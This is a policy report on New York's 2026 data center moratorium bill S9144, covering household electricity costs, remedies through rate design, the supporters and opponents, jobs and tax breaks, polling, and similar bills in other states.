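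Higher wholesale prices may cost households more than new transmission lines do. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, with 68 percent of the increase coming from wholesale prices and 32 percent from transmission. The same increase would add $9.36 a month to the bill of a household using 571 kilowatt-hours, New York's monthly average.

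The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers did not share in transmission costs. The study assumes that companies will build every announced project, so its results show what could happen and are not a forecast.

Canceled projects can leave other customers paying stranded costs for decades, because power lines and plants can last 40 years or more.

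### How a data center can lower bills

A new data center also helps pay the grid's fixed costs, and households gain if this saves them more than any rise in wholesale prices costs them. Suppose a utility charges all customers the same rate, sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, and has $1 billion in annual fixed costs. If a data center buys another 1 million megawatt-hours a year and needs new equipment costing $60 million a year, fixed costs fall from $100 to about $96.36 per megawatt-hour. Households then gain if wholesale prices rise by less than about $3.64 per megawatt-hour.

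| | Before | After, if the wholesale price rises $2 | After, if it rises $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $1,000 million | $1,060 million | $1,060 million |
| Electricity sold | 10 million MWh | 11 million MWh | 11 million MWh |
| Fixed cost per MWh | $100.00 | $96.36 | $96.36 |
| Wholesale price per MWh | $50.00 | $52.00 | $55.00 |
| Total per MWh | $150.00 | $148.36 | $151.36 |

The other customers save money as long as the wholesale price rises by less than $3.64. In practice, data centers often pay a lower rate than households, which reduces the saving.

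Until recently, the saving seems to have been the larger effect in much of the country. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. This does not prove that data centers kept prices down, because companies may build them in states where they expect power to stay cheap. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), the consultancy E3's review of earlier studies, found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past.

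*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to solve this problem using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways. States with more planned highway therefore attracted more data centers for a reason that should have little to do with today's electricity prices. The paper uses the differences in planned highway between states to estimate the effect of data centers, after adjusting for each state's population and economic output.

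One study found that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 1.2 percent. For 2019 to 2024, the effect was about half as large. A simpler comparison of each state with itself over time showed almost no effect.

Two of the three authors work for EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities largely fund. The method also assumes that the highway plan had no other influence on electricity prices, which is hard to prove. Still, the result fits the laboratory's findings and is strong evidence against the idea that data centers had raised household bills across the country by 2024.

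The study does not contradict the PJM figures. It ends in 2024, before the sharp rise in capacity prices reached customers. It also measures long-run effects, including new power plants, while the PJM estimates concern a market where supply has not kept up. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. There are already signs of a change. Inflation-adjusted prices had been falling in Virginia and Texas but rose in both states in 2025.

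### What carries over to New York

Household electricity prices in New York rose 58 percent between March 2021 and March 2026, compared with 42 percent nationally, according to McCullough. Data centers are unlikely to be the main reason. In the second quarter of 2025, wholesale costs in the state were 36 to 75 percent higher than a year earlier, even though average demand had fallen 2 percent. Potomac Economics (2025), which monitors New York's market, attributed the increase mainly to natural gas prices, which rose 59 to 68 percent.

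The highway study offers little guidance on New York. It compares states within regions, and New York is a region by itself, so the result depends almost entirely on other states. The general argument about fixed costs does apply. E3 lists New York among the states where prices rose most, and demand there has been weak, which leaves fewer sales to cover the cost of the grid. A new data center could help cover that cost in an area where power lines and plants have spare capacity.

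What happened in PJM could happen in New York if supply runs short. New York also pays power plants for capacity, and its reserve margin has shrunk to a few hundred megawatts. But it buys capacity in seasonal and monthly auctions, much closer to the time of use than PJM does, so data centers that are still years from opening should affect its capacity prices less than they affect PJM's. Once large sites open, they could raise New York's prices sharply unless developers have added enough supply.

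Even with a moratorium, data centers in states such as Virginia and Pennsylvania could still raise New York's electricity prices, because the state trades electricity with PJM and buys gas in a national market.

### Remedies that do not need a pause

Regulators can address many of these costs by creating a separate rate class for large customers. They set a size threshold, calculate the cost of serving customers above it, and set rates to recover that cost. Without a separate class, a data center may pay the same rates as a factory or office building even if it needs far more new equipment.

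The rules for such a class can also include:

- **Upfront payment:** the developer pays for new lines and substations before the utility builds them.
- **Minimum payments:** the data center pays for most of the power capacity it reserved, even if it uses less.
- **Long contracts and exit fees:** a company that leaves early pays part of what it would have owed.

Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 30, and the grid charge is $10,000 per megawatt a month. If the data center pays only for what it uses, the utility collects $300,000 a month. If it must pay for at least 80 percent of what it reserved, the utility collects $800,000. Minimum payments can also discourage developers from requesting far more power than they need.

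States including Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts. Oregon law requires utilities to charge data centers different rates from other industries. Most of these policies are too new for anyone to measure their effect on household bills. They can also be hard to apply, because a new transmission line may serve a data center and thousands of other customers.

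Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study estimating that a typical 100-megawatt data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve, which left other customers with less to pay. The study covered sites in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. The benefit depends on regulators making data centers pay for their own grid upgrades.

None of these payments fully addresses wholesale and capacity prices, which accounted for most of the household cost in the Texas model and the PJM estimates. Extra supply or lower demand at peak times would do more to address them. PJM has announced a faster connection process for data centers that pay for new power plants. It also plans to let grid operators cut power in emergencies to some data centers that don't. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher costs,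 though the pledge is weaker than a binding rate.

S9144 goes further than most rate classes because it would make data centers pay for the increases they cause in wholesale and capacity prices. New York's Public Service Commission could consider a separate class without a moratorium, through the proceeding it opened in early 2026, and the June Act also has a clause on this. The argument for a pause is that data centers might connect before the new rates are ready. Delaware dealt with this by pausing connections above 25 megawatts while it wrote its rules. Under S9144, the commission could not issue the required orders until at least three years after enactment, so households could wait longer for that protection than if the commission acted under its existing powers.

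## Support and opposition, February to May 2026

The sponsors of S9144, the business lobby and the electricians' union all said developers should pay to connect data centers to the grid, and hardly anyone argued that households should. The three groups disagreed about whether construction should wait until the state had written its rules, and about what New York would lose by waiting.

### The first week

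French (2026) first reported the bill on 6 February in *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*, noting that Krueger chairs the Senate's powerful Finance Committee. Other outlets presented the bill as part of a national trend, since New York was the sixth state with such a proposal that year. Engadget's *New York lawmakers introduce bill that aims to halt data center development* correctly gave the minimum length as three years and 90 days. But it repeated without comment the bill's claim that household electricity rates rose 13 percent in 2025, about twice the real figure.

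In the property press, Walter-Warner's *New York lawmakers introduce data center development moratorium* focused more on the building boom, citing a forecast that spending on data center construction would grow 23 percent in 2026. Neither article quoted an opponent. As early as 9 February, the law firm DLA Piper warned that the moratorium could affect half-built sites.

### The sponsors' reasons

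Krueger mainly emphasized the risks of data centers. In the launch statement that Food & Water Watch published, she called New York "completely unprepared" and said data centers do little or nothing for the local economy. She also warned that the AI boom could be a bubble, and that if it collapses, utility customers could be left paying for equipment nobody needs.

Her strongest argument is that demand may be a bubble, because overbuilding is harder to undo than delay. A developer can build a delayed project later if demand lasts, but customers may pay for an unneeded power line for decades. Opponents answer that the state can require financial guarantees from developers instead, but this works only if the guarantees are in place before the projects connect.

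Kelles argued that New York already has strong environmental and climate laws, but that they protect people only if the state understands cumulative effects and regulates accordingly. A planning board in Genesee County, for example, has little reason to consider what happens to the grid if Lansing and Massena approve their sites too.

Gonzalez wanted clear guidelines on energy use before the state accepted any more data centers. At the May rally she stressed the size of the queue, and in early June she told reporters that a pause would let the state "plan for our energy future".

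### A coalition with different aims

The campaign began with more than 50 groups in December 2025. A letter dated 2 March 2026, published by Food & Water Watch, had about 100 signers, including Greenpeace USA, several orders of Catholic sisters, lake associations and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible. The letter repeated the mistaken claim that proposed data centers would use twice as much electricity as all the state's households.

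By 13 May the count had passed 150, and the coalition had roughly tripled in five months. That day more than 100 people rallied at the Capitol, and activists then met with 50 legislative offices, according to Food & Water Watch. A week later nearly 500 small business owners signed their own letter, which stressed the threat to tourism and farming (Food & Water Watch's *Nearly 500 NY Small Businesses Back Statewide Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026)). These are the organizers' own numbers, and the March list includes a design firm and a plant nursery alongside statewide organizations.

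Its members did not all want the same thing:

- The Public Utility Law Project, which represents utility customers, worried about bills and wanted time to study the effects on the grid and the environment. Strong rate rules might meet much of its concern.
- NYPIRG, a student-directed public interest group, complained of noise, water use, ratepayer subsidies and secrecy. It hoped New York would show other states how to regulate the industry.
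- Seneca Lake Guardian said developers' plans reached communities without the information residents needed to judge them.
- New York City DSA, a socialist organization, objected to the purpose of the buildings. It described AI as an industry "meant to replace human labor" and called for public power. No limit on noise or water would answer that.

Food & Water Watch's argument was slightly at odds with the sponsors' case for the bill. Its organizer Eric Weltman said "we know enough" to be certain that unfettered expansion is one of the biggest threats of this generation, while the sponsors justified the pause by saying the state did not yet know enough. The two positions are compatible while the ban lasts, but they would probably conflict once DEC proposed rules under which building could resume.

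The League of Women Voters of NYS's *Memorandum of Support* (2026) compares the push for data centers with the earlier push for fracking (high-pressure drilling for natural gas) and the 2022 push for proof-of-work cryptocurrency mining. It also warns that data centers could return heated water to lakes and streams, harming fishing, farming and wineries. Opponents could also use the fracking example, because New York's review of fracking took years, with drilling on hold, and ended in a ban.

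### The opposition

In May, the Capital Region Chamber published a joint memo against the bill, signed by twenty-one organizations. The signers included the Business Council, the technology associations TechNet and Tech:NYC, builders' groups and chambers of commerce. The power company Constellation, which would profit from new demand, also signed.

Opponents argued that data centers did not cause New York's problems with power costs and reliability. That is largely true of the past, since the state has few large data centers. They also argued that data centers had become more efficient, with computing output rising 550 percent between 2010 and 2018 while electricity use rose 6 percent, which works out to about six times as much computing per kilowatt-hour. But that period ended before the AI boom that prompted the bill, and their electricity use has since grown quickly.

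They instead proposed a "holistic review" of energy, environmental and economic questions, possibly within the PSC's existing proceeding, while agencies continued to issue permits. The review would cover much of what the sponsors wanted to know, but the PSC regulates utilities and could not set the noise and water rules that S9144 assigns to DEC.

Construction unions had a more direct stake. Laborers' Local 435 and Carpenters Local 277 backed the STAMP project at its March hearing. In early June, the state Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, opposed even the one-year pause, Newsday (2026) reported. IBEW Local 43's *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, an undated letter from an electricians' union in central New York, also objects to S9144A by number. Nationally, Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction,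 AI Use* (2026) describes a split between union members who expect jobs from data centers and those who expect to lose their jobs to AI.

### How many jobs

A finished data center employs few people for its size. Industry representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. The STAMP project would have 125 employees in 2.2 million square feet, or one for every 17,600 square feet. Edwards Vacuum promised one job per 400 square feet at its factory in the same park, according to The Batavian.

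Job promises can also be too low. According to *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break* (Kinniburgh, 2026), JPMorganChase promised five jobs at its first data center in Orangeburg, a suburb north of New York City, and last reported 25.

JLARC reports that data center construction employs about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and that each building takes 12 to 18 months. For STAMP, Rivers (2026), in *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition*, reports an estimate of 1,200 construction workers over five years, with a payroll of $505 million. Genesee County's development agency, GCEDC, had advertised "more than 6,000 construction jobs", probably by counting each year of work as a job, since 1,200 workers for five years make 6,000 years of work.

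The same figures allow a check on pay. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance says the industry pays blue-collar workers more than $200,000 a year. At STAMP:

$505 million ÷ (1,200 workers × 5 years) = about $84,000 per worker per year

The true average would be higher if fewer than 1,200 people worked there in some years, but it would reach $200,000 only if the workforce were much smaller.

In Virginia, construction accounts for $6.4 billion of the $9.1 billion that data centers add to the state's economy each year, according to figures in a George Mason University brief (2026). Most of the benefit therefore lasts only while companies keep building. Krueger's remark about the local economy is nearly right about permanent jobs but wrong about construction, which a moratorium would stop. The electricians add that substations and power lines create years of further work away from the site.

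### Tax revenue and tax breaks

In 2024 the Rockland County Industrial Development Agency approved nearly $77 million in sales tax breaks for JPMorganChase to expand in Orangeburg. The bank promised one permanent job. Nobody came to the public hearing, and an official closed it after 20 minutes.

| Project | Tax breaks or state spending | Permanent jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase expansion, Orangeburg | $77 million | 1 | $77 million |
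| Stream data center, STAMP | $1.46 billion | 125 | $11.7 million |
| Tesla factory, Buffalo | $959 million | 1,480 | $648,000 |

The Tesla figures come from Heaney (2026), a critic of the STAMP deal. Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job* gives a figure of $736,000 per job for the chipmaker Micron's planned factory complex near Syracuse.

Steven Porath, who runs the Rockland agency, told Kinniburgh that cost per job is an outdated measure. He expected more than 1,400 temporary construction jobs and over $100 million in local economic benefits from a site that was once full of asbestos and paid no taxes. He has a point, because a building with one employee can still pay taxes that support a school district. A better test is to compare what a company would pay with what the government would excuse it from paying. The table makes this comparison for STAMP,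 using GCEDC's figures as Rivers reports them. For the state's share of the electricity tax, it assumes the even split that Orleans Hub described.

| Stream's project at STAMP | Local governments and agencies | State |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to county, town and schools over 30 years | $285.8 million | none listed |
| Sales tax on electricity over 30 years | $270 million | $270 million |
| Fees to GCEDC | $146 million | none |
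| Fire district fees over 30 years | $5.1 million | none |
| **Total Stream would pay** | **$706.9 million** | **$270 million** |
| **Sales and mortgage tax it would not pay** | **$731.6 million** | **$731.6 million** |

If Stream would build only with the exemptions, local governments and agencies gain about $707 million, a large sum for a rural county. If it would build anyway, they give up $732 million in taxes and get little in return beyond GCEDC's fee. The table excludes income taxes on wages and the $268 million Stream would spend on electrical equipment at the park.

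The state does worse than the county under either assumption. In Virginia, too, the state has recovered only about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar of sales tax it exempted, according to the George Mason brief, although some localities have done very well. *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, an advocacy handout in the Minnesota House's committee papers, reports that data centers paid $733 million in property taxes in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2024, a third of the county's property tax revenue. New York towns could not expect as much from each building, because Loudoun taxes the computer equipment inside, while New York's property tax covers only land and buildings.

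S9144 would delay these deals without changing their terms. Kelles and Senator Rachel May introduced a separate bill that would cap subsidies from local agencies at $500,000 per job and ban them for projects using more than 100 megawatts. The cap alone would limit Stream's subsidies to $62.5 million, and the power limit would make it ineligible for any.

### Would the projects go elsewhere?

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued that companies would build in other states and stay there, because supply chains and long-term commitments follow the data centers. The electricians' union also objected on climate grounds, arguing that demand for computing would not disappear and projects would move to states with weaker environmental rules and more fossil-fuel power.

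No systematic study appears to have examined whether data centers move when a state restricts them, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Investigative Post (2026) reports that Stream abandoned its first STAMP plan after the Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued, then returned with a larger plan for the same park. When Lansing was considering a local moratorium, a TeraWulf executive said the Cayuga site would eventually be developed despite any delays, according to The Ithacan. Both companies wanted sites that already had power connections, which are hard to find. But neither faced a statewide ban of more than three years, and Stream hoped to begin operating in 2027.

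Companies also differ in how freely they can choose a location. A bank may want its servers near Manhattan, while a company that trains AI models has many more options. Good Jobs First's *Let's rein in Big Tech's dominance* argues that cheap electricity and a cool climate matter far more than subsidies. But Fortune (2026) cites the Tax Foundation's estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment, which makes sales tax a significant cost. The supporters' best reply is that if the cool weather, fresh water and existing power equipment Kelles describes attract developers to New York now, many should still be interested after the pause.

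The climate argument depends on which power plants would serve the site. A 500 MW data center at full load uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year. If New York gas plants supplied it, at 430 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would cause about 1.9 million metric tons of emissions a year. If the data center moved to another state, emissions would be about the same on gas power, or about 4.4 million tons if it kept coal plants running there. In both cases, New York would come closer to its own climate targets, but global emissions would not fall. A moratorium cuts global emissions only if some projects never get built, or if delayed projects end up with cleaner power than they would have had.

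### Local control and the governor

Hochul's January speech had addressed what data centers should pay for power. In late May, she told reporters that data centers were "a local decision for municipalities," but added that she was looking at the issue "intensely" (Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*). She had not ruled out signing a bill.

*New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (King, 2026) reported that Mark Masse, the head of GCEDC, accused the legislature of trying to "thwart home rule". Masse said construction at STAMP could begin within weeks of local approval. Under the bill, towns could still reject a data center but could no longer approve one.

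Supporters replied that the effects cross town lines. Buffalo Niagara Waterkeeper (2026), which works to protect a watershed of more than a million acres, wrote to senators that local decision makers could not easily understand the industry's cumulative effects. Some local officials also wanted help from the state. Dan Panico, the Republican supervisor of Brookhaven on Long Island, asked state lawmakers to support a regional approach to siting data centers while his town considered its own moratorium.

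Home rule is also a weaker argument when a local agency waives state taxes. About half the sales tax that JPMorganChase and Stream would avoid belongs to the state, so state legislators can fairly claim a say. That would justify taking state taxes out of local deals, as Reinvent Albany's director, John Kaehny, has proposed, but it does not by itself justify overruling a town's zoning.

### A pause that works as a ban

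The Taxpayers Protection Alliance said S9144A would "effectively kill" data center construction in New York. Smythe Anderson of the Digital Power Network, a coalition of bitcoin miners and digital infrastructure companies, told King that a moratorium would signal that New York was not open for business. IBEW Local 43 said developers might rush to build before the ban began.

The sponsors said they intended to let building resume. Krueger spoke in May of policies for "smart data center development", and the bill orders DEC to write rules for future projects. But the bill's text supported the opponents on one point, because it set no latest end date for the ban. A developer choosing a site in 2026 could not tell a lender when New York would issue permits again, and an investor may treat an unknown delay much like a refusal.

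### What New Yorkers told pollsters

There seems to be no public poll of New Yorkers on S9144 from before June. The closest is a March survey of 810 residents by the Siena Research Institute (2026), which had no question about data centers. In that survey, 43 percent said AI's disadvantages were too great, and 37 percent said its advantages outweighed them.

Siena polled on the shorter moratorium after the legislature passed it. In June it asked whether "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York" would be good or bad for the state, and in August whether the moratorium was the right or wrong decision.

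| | 17–23 June | 3–6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,120 registered voters | 691 likely voters |
| Margin of error | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Good for New York / right decision | 46% | 52% |
| Bad for New York / wrong decision | 21% | 25% |
| In the middle, or no answer | 33% | 23% |
| Democrats, for and against | 53–16 | 61–23 |
| Republicans, for and against | 40–27 | 40–27 |
| Upstate, for and against | 45–24 | 54–20 |

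The two surveys used different questions and sampled different kinds of voters, so the rise from 46 to 52 percent may not be a real change. The June result was a plurality, although WXXI News (2026) reported it as a majority. Siena's pollster, Steven Greenberg, told the station that the usual partisan divide was missing. In Siena's June poll (2026), 58 percent of union households were favorable, compared with 42 percent of other households, despite the building trades' campaign. Most union members do not work in construction. The gap between union and other households had almost closed by Siena's August poll (2026).

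On Long Island, 47 percent backed the one-year pause and 19 percent called it bad for the state, according to a separate Newsday and Siena poll.

The Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank, gave people more choices in its July survey, *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026). Fifty-nine percent would require data centers to take steps to keep energy prices from rising, so many people who like a one-year pause may want conditions on data centers rather than a lasting ban. None of these polls covered a pause of three years or more, or the jobs and tax revenue a town might lose.

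## Moratorium bills in other states in 2026

Legislators in at least 16 states, including New York, introduced bills in their 2025–26 sessions to pause data center construction. As of early December 2026, none appears to have become law. The legislatures of Maine, Vermont and New York each passed a bill, but the governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed theirs. New York's bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

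### The first seven states

Counting New York, at least seven states had moratorium bills when Krueger and Gonzalez introduced theirs. Early coverage counted six, but the published lists differ. McWard (2026), in *VT Data Center Overview*, listed Georgia, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Vermont, Virginia and New York for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers. A Yahoo Finance list in a document on the Oregon Legislature's website has Maryland in place of South Dakota. Maryland's bill dated from 14 January and South Dakota's from 4 February.

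| Bill | Main sponsors | Size threshold | What it would pause | Until | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 1012 | Ruwa Romman (D), with co-sponsors from both parties | None | Local permits | 1 March 2027 | Never passed the House |
| Maryland HB 120 | Mark Fisher and three others (all R) | None | Construction, and all state and local approvals | The state requires new data centers to come with new power generation | Died after a February hearing |
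| New York S9144 | Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez (D) | 20 MW | All state and local permits | At least three years and 90 days after taking effect | Legislature passed the June Act instead |
| Oklahoma SB 1488 | Kendal Sacchieri (R) | 100 MW | Construction | 1 November 2029 | Died without a floor vote |
| South Dakota SB 232 | Taffy Howard (R) | 50 MW | Construction and expansion | 30 June 2027 | Committee tabled it |
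| Vermont S.205 | — | 100 MW, AI data centers only | Siting and construction | July 2030 | Stayed in committee |
| Virginia HB 1515 | Irene Shin (D) | None in the bill | Local zoning and site plan approvals | 1 July 2028 at the latest | Committee put it off to 2027 |

The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have barred local permits until 1 March 2027, exempting any that a local government issued before 1 July 2026. That pause would have lasted about eight months, although NCSL described it as a two-year moratorium. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026), which also died, would have created a commission to assess the effects of data centers and paused permits until December 2028. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 232* (2026) has "one-year" in its title, but NCSL listed its pause as two years as well.

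Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), towns and counties could not give final approval to a new data center until utilities had met all pending requests from data centers to connect to local power lines, or until July 2028, whichever came first. The bill uses the state tax code's definition of a data center. The Rockefeller Institute of Government lists the bill's threshold as 1 MW, which is low enough to cover almost any commercial data center.

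Most of these bills failed within weeks. On 6 February, the day S9144 appeared, Virginia's House Rules Committee postponed HB 1515 to 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026). South Dakota's bill came closer to passing. A Senate committee rejected it 5–3 on 18 February, then tied 4–4 on a motion to kill it for the year. The senators argued over whether they could vote again, then tabled it, KOTA Radio reported. Howard said the committee had sided with industry lobbyists over residents.

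### Why both parties sponsored pauses

Data centers often go into rural districts that elect Republicans, and voters of both parties notice their electricity bills. *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their own communities. With opposition this broad, a legislator of either party could sponsor a pause at little political risk.

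Sacchieri, the Oklahoma Republican, focused mainly on local harms. In the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*, she objected that the state was letting developers build "anywhere and everywhere" without considering the long-term effects. SB 1488 would have had the state's utility regulator study water supply, utility rates, property values and where data centers should go. In South Dakota, residents feared noise, air pollution, higher bills and the loss of property rights, according to South Dakota News Watch.

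Among Democrats, Representative Melanie Sachs of Maine defended her bill, LD 307, as a response to thousands of people worried about energy affordability. Romman, who was running for governor of Georgia, told The Atlanta Voice that she wanted to give officials time to write regulations "before we permanently alter the landscape of our state". Her bill was more favorable to the industry than S9144, and its opening clause describes data centers as "a valuable economic resource".

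These reasons overlap a good deal. Both sides cited household costs and the need for more study, and Sacchieri's complaint about siting is similar to Romman's. Climate was more of a Democratic argument. Several of S9144's findings concern it, while Sacchieri did not mention emissions in the statement.

The sponsors disagreed more about what should follow a pause. The BayNet's *Temporary Pause on Maryland Data Centers* identifies the sponsors of Maryland's HB 120 as four Republicans. Their moratorium would have ended once the state required data centers to sit next to power plants and add new generation. Food & Water Watch, which led the campaign for New York's bill, attacked HB 120 in a press release, *MD House Considering Bill Encouraging Gas & Nuclear to Power Data Centers* (2026), that predicted a large buildout of dirty energy. A Maryland Republican and a New York environmentalist could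 both want construction to stop while disagreeing about whether to build more gas plants.

Support for local control, a traditional Republican cause, worked against statewide moratoriums. Opponents of South Dakota's bill, including local officials, argued that towns and counties should decide for themselves. The legislature agreed and passed SB 135, which keeps the state from limiting local power to restrict or prohibit data centers. Counties can therefore impose their own moratoriums.

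Bipartisan sponsorship also did not lead to bipartisan votes. All three legislatures that passed a moratorium had Democratic majorities. In Maine, Democratic legislators backed the bill almost unanimously but did not get enough other votes to override a veto. In Vermont, every Republican present voted to uphold a veto.

### Whether S9144 was the strongest bill

On the day S9144 appeared, Food & Water Watch called it the strongest data center moratorium bill in the country, though whether it was depends on how "strongest" is defined.

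The New York bill's 20 MW threshold was much lower than the 100 MW threshold in the Oklahoma and Vermont bills, but the Georgia and Maryland bills had no threshold and would have stopped small data centers too.

S9144's pause was not clearly the longest. If the bill had become law on 1 July 2026, permits could have resumed on 29 October 2029 at the earliest, three days before Oklahoma's ban would have ended and about eight months before Vermont's. The Oklahoma and Vermont bills set fixed end dates, while S9144's pause could have continued for years if New York's agencies were slow. Maryland's bill had no end date.

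S9144 was broader than most of the other states' bills because it would have stopped both state and local permits. Georgia's and Virginia's bills applied only to local governments, so state agencies could have kept issuing permits. Maryland's HB 120 would also have stopped both kinds of permits. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), it would have prohibited construction of any data center that did not yet have every permit it needed as well. A developer with a building permit but no air permit would therefore have had to stop building in Maryland, but could have continued under S9144.

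S9144 set the most demanding conditions for resuming construction. DEC had to finish a study and issue rules, and the PSC had to issue its orders on costs. Oklahoma's bill required only a study and recommendations. Maryland's required a new law, but the legislature could have passed one in a single session.

Maryland's HB 120 was the stricter ban, while S9144 proposed the most regulation to follow a moratorium. An environmental group that opposed Maryland's bill could reasonably call New York's the strongest, but a developer would probably have feared Maryland's more.

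### Maine's bill and the Jay project

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium. LD 307 would have stopped approvals of data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, though Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) gives the end date as October. Meanwhile, a state council would have studied data centers' effects on the grid, electricity bills, air and water. Sachs wanted to give the state time to write rules before the industry outgrew them, as it had elsewhere.

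Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the U.S. Senate, vetoed the bill on 24 April. She called a moratorium "appropriate", given what large data centers had done in other states, but objected that the bill made no exception for a project in Jay, a town in western Maine whose paper mill had closed in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reported that she would have signed it with that exception.

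The town had worked for two years to bring a $550 million data center to the mill site. NTD's *Maine Governor Vetoes Landmark Legislation to Temporarily Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports that Mills said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and substantial property tax revenue. The project was under contract and had several of its permits.

On those figures, the Jay project would create one permanent job for every $5.5 million invested, compared with one for every $155 million at Stream's project at STAMP in Genesee County. The Jay figures are promises, and other data centers have created both more and fewer jobs than promised. Still, 100 jobs matter a great deal in a small town that has lost its main employer, and Mills used to live in the same county.

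Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" and said the governor had ignored the advice of her own AI task force. On 29 April the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override the veto, according to 98.9 WCLZ's *Maine lawmakers fail to overturn governor's veto of data center moratorium*.

Mills then did part of what the bill would have done. On the day of the override vote, she created a 15-member advisory council, whose recommendations are due in January 2027. Developers can keep building while the council works. She also signed LD 713, which bars new data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

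The Jay dispute shows why it is hard to decide on exceptions to a moratorium. Without any, a moratorium can stop a project that a town badly wants, but developers are likely to respond to each exception by asking for their own. S9144 had no exception for projects under way. The June Act exempts projects that have started construction, so one like Jay's, with a contract and only some of its permits, might not have qualified.

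### Vermont's veto and the later bills

Vermont's S.205 did not advance, but the legislature passed a different data center bill, H.727, late in its session. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it, saying that existing state rules addressed the concerns behind it. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative activity* (2026) counts H.727 as a moratorium, although the bill's official title refers to "sustainable data center deployment".

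The Senate had passed H.727 by 26–3, but the House vote to override the veto failed 83–52, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*. Many members were absent, and the override fell seven votes short of the 90 needed with 135 members voting.

The number of states with moratorium bills had grown to 11 by early March, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that News From The States reported. NCSL's count reached 15 by July, according to North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Combining the published lists gives 16 states, plus Missouri, where a bill that applied only to St. Louis died. Delaware and North Carolina are among the 16, and North Carolina's HB 1189 was still in committee in mid-June. The table gives the terms of other bills that followed the first seven.

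| State and bill | Terms | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 5594 and HB 5595 | No approvals by local governments or the utility regulator until April 2027 | In committee |
| Minnesota HF 4888 / SF 4298 | No permits for sites of 100 MW or more until the utility regulator reports, and at least until July 2027 | Died |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | No construction for one year | Died |
| Pennsylvania HB 2533 | Three-year pause for sites of 25 MW or more; towns could ban them outright | Introduced |
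| South Carolina H 5286 | No state or local approvals or incentives until 2028 | In committee |
| Wisconsin SB 1061 / AB 1099 | No data center of 100 MW or more could operate until the state met certain conditions | Died |

Wisconsin's bill was the most severe of these. The Rockefeller Institute reads it as applying to data centers already running, which S9144 would not have covered. The Wisconsin bill's conditions included a statewide planning authority and a ban on passing data centers' energy and water costs to households.

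So many bills died partly because many state legislatures meet for only a few months. A bill that is introduced in February and divides a committee has little chance of becoming law that year. Some of the bills will probably return. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) said the industry would be watching for a new version of Oklahoma's bill in 2027. In October, Virginia lawmakers proposed new moratoriums, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

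Local governments acted far more often than states did. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. These include regulations as well as moratoriums, so the number of outright pauses is smaller. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban with 88 percent in favor. McGuireWoods calls it the first in the country passed by public vote.

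A town can pass a moratorium in one evening, often with the people who would live beside the site attending the meeting. But it cannot decide how utilities divide costs across a state or stop the next town from approving the same project.

### After New York's order

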